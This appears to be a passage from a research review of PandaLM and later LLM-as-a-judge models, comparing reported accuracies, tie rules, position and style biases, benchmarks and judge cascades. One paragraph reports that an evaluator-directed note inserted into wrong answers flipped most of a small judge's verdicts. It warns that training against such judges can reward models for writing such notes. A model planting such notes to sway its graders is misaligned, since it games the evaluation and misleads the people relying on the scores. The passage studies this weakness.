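Other groups have since run PandaLM-7B on the same test set. Huang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 69.0 per cent, almost ten points above the developers' own figure, and Yang, Feng and colleagues measured 65.8 per cent in *FairJudge* (2026). The table also includes JudgeLM, which Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained on GPT-4's verdicts on 100,000 questions. The first column of figures comes from the PandaLM and JudgeLM developers.

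| Judge | First reported (%) | Huang and colleagues (%) | Yang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 59.3 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 65.1 | 68.2 | 66.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0 | 64.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 66.5 | 75.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 76.0 | 64.8 |

Huang and colleagues do not explain the gap. A different model or an unusual prompt is unlikely to have caused it, because they used the released weights and nearly the same prompt as in training. The most likely cause is the tie rule, since they do not mention swapping the order of the answers or counting conflicting verdicts as ties.

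PandaLM-7B originally called a tie on about 235 pairs for which people had chosen a winner. When its verdicts for the two orders conflict, at most one can be right, so judging in a single order would recover on average at most half of these pairs, or about 117. The tie rule could therefore account for the whole gap of 97, but only if most of those ties came from conflicting verdicts.

Other results fit this explanation less well. GPT-3.5 gained only 1.4 points in the tests by Huang and colleagues, although it had called even more ties. GPT-4 gained nine, but they used a version from November 2023, which may have been a better judge. Yang and colleagues report an average recall of 48.9 per cent for PandaLM-7B, almost exactly what a judge with the same accuracy would have if it found no ties. Running the released model on each pair of answers in both orders and counting the contradictions would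 settle the question with little compute.

DeepSeek-V3's scores from the two outside groups differ by eleven points, so the test procedure can affect a score more than the choice of judge does. Comparisons within one column are safer. GPT-4 leads PandaLM-7B by 7.2 points in the developers' tests and by 6.8 in Huang and colleagues' tests, so the gap between the two models is better established than the accuracy of either.

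Comparing figures from different columns can mislead. Zhu and colleagues report 75.2 per cent for their largest judge, JudgeLM-33B, and conclude that it can outperform its teacher, GPT-4, on this test. They take their GPT-4 figure, 66.5 per cent, from the PandaLM paper. Huang and colleagues measured 75.8 per cent for GPT-4, slightly higher than JudgeLM-33B's score.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

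Newer judges score higher. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a fine-tuned judge reaches 70.3 per cent after training on about a twentieth as much data as JudgeLM. Yang and colleagues report 76.8 per cent for their own FairJudge-8B. They also tested Qwen3-8B, a general open model of about the same size as PandaLM-7B, with no special training as a judge. It scored 70.1 per cent on PandaLM's own test set, against 65.8 for PandaLM-7B. The general open models that PandaLM's developers had tried three years earlier, in 2023, were useless as judges.

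*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports the highest of these scores, for judges that reason at length before giving a verdict. RRM-32B reaches 78.8 per cent, or 80.2 per cent when it judges each pair 16 times and takes the majority verdict. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, reaches 78.7 per cent in the same comparison. The RRM judges must always choose a winner, and their F1 scores are too high to be averages over win, loss and tie if they never predict a tie. The researchers therefore probably left out the 105 ties, which would make the task easier and the scores hard to compare with PandaLM's.

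That comparison also lists 66.5 per cent for a January 2024 version of GPT-4. The model's accuracy and F1 score are the same as in the PandaLM paper, so they were probably copied rather than measured again. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have long been superseded, so beating their scores does not show that a judge matches a current general model.

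## What do other groups' tests show about PandaLM and about judge models in general?

Other groups have tested PandaLM-7B on answers and tasks unlike those in its own test set. It usually did far worse than GPT-4, although the way researchers count ties lowers some of its scores. Tests of newer judges show that some of its faults are still common.

### Swapping the answers

Zhu and colleagues tested PandaLM-7B on their own validation set, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. Its verdict stayed the same for 74.8 per cent of the pairs, compared with 68.9 per cent for GPT-3.5, 85.8 per cent for GPT-4 and 91.4 per cent for the largest JudgeLM. PandaLM was more consistent than GPT-3.5, which had labelled its training data, perhaps because its developers had removed the samples on which GPT-3.5 gave conflicting verdicts.

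If PandaLM contradicted itself equally often on its own test set, about 250 of its 297 ties there could come from contradictions. The tie rule would then explain much of the gap between the developers' accuracy figure and the higher one from Huang and colleagues.

Zhu and colleagues object that the tie rule doubles the computation and leaves the judge as unreliable as before. They instead added copies of their training pairs with the answers swapped. In a small experiment with 3,500 training samples, this raised consistency from 73.5 to 78.9 per cent, but agreement with GPT-4 rose by less than a point.

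Several of PandaLM's developers, including Yidong Wang, have since revised the rule. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up the probability of each outcome over the two orders and chooses the outcome with the highest total. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60 per cent chance of being better and answer B 35 per cent in one order, but gives A 45 per cent and B 50 per cent in the other. The old rule calls a tie because the verdicts conflict, while the new rule chooses A because its total is 105, against 85 for B.

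They found that ties caused most of the contradictions between comparisons, such as rating A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of small groups of answers with a contradiction of this kind or a circular preference fell from 15.2 to 4.4 per cent. Such contradictions matter for a search like PandaLM's, which compared configurations one after another and kept the winner, because the final winner can depend on the order of the comparisons.

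Position bias has nearly disappeared in the strongest recent models. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five general models pairs of identical answers, and the shares of verdicts for the first and second answer differed by at most 0.04. This test is easy because the judge only has to notice that the answers are the same. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used pairs with real differences and found that swapping the order of the answers changed only 0.9 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on JudgeBench, a difficult benchmark.

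The order of the answers still affects the verdicts of cheaper judges. On 83 of the same 350 pairs, GPT-4.1 mini chose whichever answer came first in both orders. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found that Kev-4B, an open judge with four billion parameters, changed its verdict on 38.6 per cent of the pairs when the order was swapped.

### Polished but wrong answers

LLMBar is a benchmark of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In its four adversarial sets, the wrong answer looks better on the surface, for example because it is longer or more fluent. Huang and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

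| LLMBar set | PandaLM-7B | JudgeLM-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (not adversarial) | 59.0 | 62.0 | 93.5 |
| Neighbor | 16.5 | 23.1 | 64.2 |
| GPTInst | 21.7 | 26.1 | 76.6 |
| GPTOut | 42.6 | 46.8 | 76.6 |
| Manual | 26.1 | 28.3 | 75.0 |

PandaLM's four adversarial scores are all below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. "Tie" is never correct on LLMBar, so a judge that often calls ties can score below 50 per cent without preferring the wrong answers. But ties alone are unlikely to explain why PandaLM fell from 59.0 per cent on the natural pairs to 16.5 per cent on Neighbor, where the wrong answer responds to a similar but different instruction. JudgeLM-7B shows the same pattern with far fewer ties, so both judges probably prefer polished answers to correct ones.

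General models' verdicts also depend on presentation. Soumik wrote pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with headings, lists and other markdown and the other in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. These biases are much larger than the position biases in the same study.

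Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so preferring it is not necessarily a mistake. To check, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. With so few pairs and people, the size of the gap is uncertain. The models differed more on length. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones.

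The newest general models are less easily misled by a polished style. Li and colleagues tested judges on RM-Bench, which presents the same right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 91.8 per cent when both answers had the same style and 90.1 per cent when the wrong one was more elaborate. The accuracy of Jev, a cheap commercial judge that outputs probabilities without generating text, fell from 85.4 to 76.6 per cent. In Subramanian's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.4 per cent on LLMBar as a whole.

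Subramanian also inserted a note to the evaluator in the wrong answer of each pair. The note reversed 77.3 per cent of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, but only 0.4 per cent of Opus 5.5's. This weakness is most dangerous when a developer trains a model to earn good verdicts from the judge, because the training can reward the model for writing such text.

### Tasks outside the training format

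PandaLM was trained to compare two answers to a single instruction. Huang and colleagues tested it on MT-Bench, where the judge compares conversations of several turns, and measured an accuracy of 55.2 per cent, against 66.9 per cent for GPT-4. PandaLM was still the best of the four fine-tuned judges they tested there.

PandaLM did worse on safety. On SALAD-Bench, where a judge must pick the safer of two responses, PandaLM-7B scored 57.0 per cent, JudgeLM-7B 82.5 and GPT-3.5 95.5. PandaLM had learned from GPT-3.5's verdicts on ordinary instructions, but it did not acquire GPT-3.5's ability to judge safety from them.

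Extra information can also make PandaLM worse. When Zhu and colleagues added a reference answer to the prompt, PandaLM's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 68.6 to 63.8 per cent, and its consistency when the order of the two answers was swapped fell from 74.8 to 55.4 per cent. PandaLM's training template had no place for a reference answer in the input. Newer judges can benefit from one. In Subramanian's tests, a reference answer from GPT-5.6 raised Jev's accuracy on JudgeBench from 82.3 to 91.4 per cent.

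Changing the prompt did not help PandaLM either. When Huang and colleagues asked it to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, its accuracy on its own test set fell from 69.0 to 68.0 per cent, and adding solved examples left it at 69.0. GPT-4's results were mixed, although Huang and colleagues describe large gains for closed models. Explaining first raised its accuracy from 75.8 to 77.1 per cent, but solved examples lowered it to 64.9.

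### Is a fine-tuned judge only a classifier?

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier". On this view, the judge learns which features of an answer pair go with each label in its training data and loses the general ability to follow instructions. It can then do well on pairs like those it was trained on but fail when the task, the format or the features that predict the label change.

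Their main evidence comes from the classifiers they trained on PandaLM's data. One of these, DeBERTa, is about 20 times smaller than PandaLM-7B and can classify text but not write it. It reached 72.3 per cent on the PandaLM test set, matching the labels slightly more often than the released PandaLM-7B, which had learned to write reasons for its judgments.

The small DeBERTa model, however, had a lower F1 score than PandaLM-7B (51.8 compared with 61.0). A judge with the same accuracy that never identified a tie correctly would have an F1 score of about 51, averaged equally over the three outcomes. DeBERTa therefore seems to have missed almost all the ties, which lowers accuracy only slightly when just a tenth of the pairs are ties.

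Even so, its accuracy counts against the PandaLM developers' claim that a judge needs to learn from reasons. Zhu and colleagues also found little benefit from training a judge to write its explanation before the scores. Agreement with GPT-4 was 75.5 per cent with the explanation first and 75.9 per cent with the scores first.

The experiment shows that PandaLM's task can be learned without generating text. It doesn't show that fine-tuning caused PandaLM's failures elsewhere, because GPT-4 is also a much stronger model than LLaMA-7B. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of model strength, researchers have to compare a fine-tuned judge with the same model before tuning. *JudgeBench* makes this comparison for the Skywork judges, which are tuned versions of Llama 3.1. The 8B judge scored 53.4 per cent, compared with 40.9 for the untuned model, and the 70B judge scored 57.4, compared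 with 52.3. Fine-tuning with suitable data can therefore improve a judge even on difficult problems.

### Problems with a correct answer

JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to questions about academic knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Only one answer in each pair is correct. GPT-4o wrote both, so their style and length give a judge little help. PandaLM-7B scored 13.1 per cent, the lowest score of any judge in the paper's main comparison.

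The judge sees each pair in both orders and is counted as right only if it chooses the correct answer both times, or chooses it once and calls a tie the other time. The paper gives 50 per cent as the random baseline, but a judge that picked one of the two answers at random each time would score only 25 per cent. A judge that chose at random among "1", "2" and "Tie" would score 33 per cent.

PandaLM's score is low mainly because it rarely chose a winner. Of its 700 verdicts, 479 were ties and 62 were unusable. The other 159 named a winner and must cover at least 80 pairs. Its score corresponds to 46 correct pairs, so it was right on at most 58 per cent of the pairs where it named a winner at least once. PandaLM preferred the wrong answer less often than its score suggests, but there is little sign that it could recognize the right one.

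Length was another problem, because PandaLM can process only 2,048 tokens. The researchers therefore cut off the beginnings of long answers and kept the ends, where the final result usually is. The two answers in a pair average about 1,120 tokens together, while PandaLM's developers had cut off its training inputs at 1,024. So PandaLM was judging longer texts than it was trained on, often with part of the argument missing.

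A judge also needs to be able to solve the problems itself. GPT-4o solved 54.6 per cent of the JudgeBench questions and judged 56.6 per cent of the pairs correctly, and the two figures were similarly close for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model tuned from LLaMA-7B is unlikely to do well on questions that GPT-4o often got wrong.

Models that reason at length before answering have scored higher. In early 2025, o3-mini reached 80.9 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. In 2026, Li and colleagues reported 93.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with each pair shown once. Swapping the order of the answers changed only 0.9 per cent of its verdicts, so it would score at least 92 per cent under the original rule. Opus 5.5 reached 94.7 per cent in Subramanian's tests, which averaged the results over both orders.

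Reasoning before a verdict also helps small models. Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6 per cent when it answered directly and 84.0 per cent when it could first reason for up to 4,000 tokens. Reasoning can therefore help a great deal on hard problems, even though short explanations added little to the fine-tuned judges. But it is slow. On a laptop, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per judgment with reasoning, while Kev-4B, a judge of the same size that does not reason, took 0.7 seconds.

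### When can a judge replace human raters?

A judge model's accuracy of 60 or 70 per cent is hard to interpret if human raters also disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge with individual raters. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 examples.

The researcher leaves out one rater at a time. For each example, the judge and the omitted rater each receive a score, which for labels such as "1", "2" and "Tie" is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label. The judge beats the omitted rater if

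P(judge scores at least as well) > P(rater scores at least as well) − ε

and the difference is statistically significant after a correction for testing several raters. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

They tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On every dataset except MT-Bench, at least one model passed. MT-Bench is the only one made up of comparisons between chatbot answers, so it is the closest to PandaLM's task. Its experts agreed with each other only 66 per cent of the time, which makes the test harder to pass because it is less clear whose labels are closer to the group's. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the procedure to data in which different people labelled different examples. In its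 experiments on real data, models passed in about half of the cases.

A rough calculation suggests that PandaLM-7B would fail on its own test set. The test set's three raters agreed on about 92 per cent of the pairs, while PandaLM matched the human label on 59 to 69 per cent, depending on who measured it. That gap of at least 23 points is larger than even the allowance for experts. GPT-4's best result, 77.1 per cent, leaves a gap of about 15 points and would be borderline. But the test set leaves out the pairs the raters disagreed on most, which sets a high standard for any judge.

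### Better small judges and cascades

Some later work tries to overcome PandaLM's weaknesses by training small judges on better data. A Skywork model with eight billion parameters scores each answer, and the higher score wins. Li and colleagues found that it reached 94.0 per cent on RewardBench, a broad benchmark of preferences, against 92.5 for GPT-6 Astra. It reached 71.1 per cent on JudgeBench, well below GPT-6, and 70.6 on the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer is more elaborate, where GPT-6 reached 90.1. Good training has made small judges competitive on ordinary comparisons, but difficult problems and polished wrong answers still mislead them.

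Another response is a cascade, in which a cheap judge decides the pairs it is confident about and a stronger judge decides the rest. Huang and colleagues built one called CascadedEval. It estimates confidence from how strongly the fine-tuned judge favours particular words in its output, corrected for how strongly the model favoured them before fine-tuning. GPT-4 then judges the half of the pairs with the lowest confidence. With JudgeLM-7B as the first judge, accuracy on the PandaLM test set rose from 68.2 to 75.1 per cent, close to GPT-4's 75.8. Huang and colleagues did not test PandaLM as the first judge.

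Li and colleagues tested a cascade from Jev to GPT-6 Astra. The cascade accepts Jev's verdict if the probability, averaged over both orders, is at least 0.9. They fixed this threshold before the main test on 1,610 pairs.

| Pairs | Jev alone (%) | Cascade (%) | GPT-6 alone (%) | Sent to GPT-6 (%) | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 25 | 27 |
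| JudgeBench | 81.3 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 65 | 67 |

The cascade saves the most money when the cheap judge is already accurate. In a later live test on 570 difficult pairs, with stricter thresholds, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2 per cent, but it passed 74 per cent of the pairs to the more expensive judge and saved only a quarter of the cost.

A cascade cannot correct a mistake that the cheap judge makes with high confidence. Jev's confidence predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer was more elaborate. The stronger judge may also make the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three other language models judged 84 of the cases that Jev got wrong with high confidence, and 242 of their 252 verdicts repeated Jev's answer.

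PandaLM's users could try a simple cascade by sending pairs with contradictory verdicts to a stronger judge instead of counting them as ties. At the rate Zhu and colleagues measured, about a quarter of the pairs would go to the stronger judge. If that judge is a closed model, however, those answers are sent to an outside provider and the verdicts may not be repeatable. A local model that reasons before judging would avoid both problems but take more computing time.
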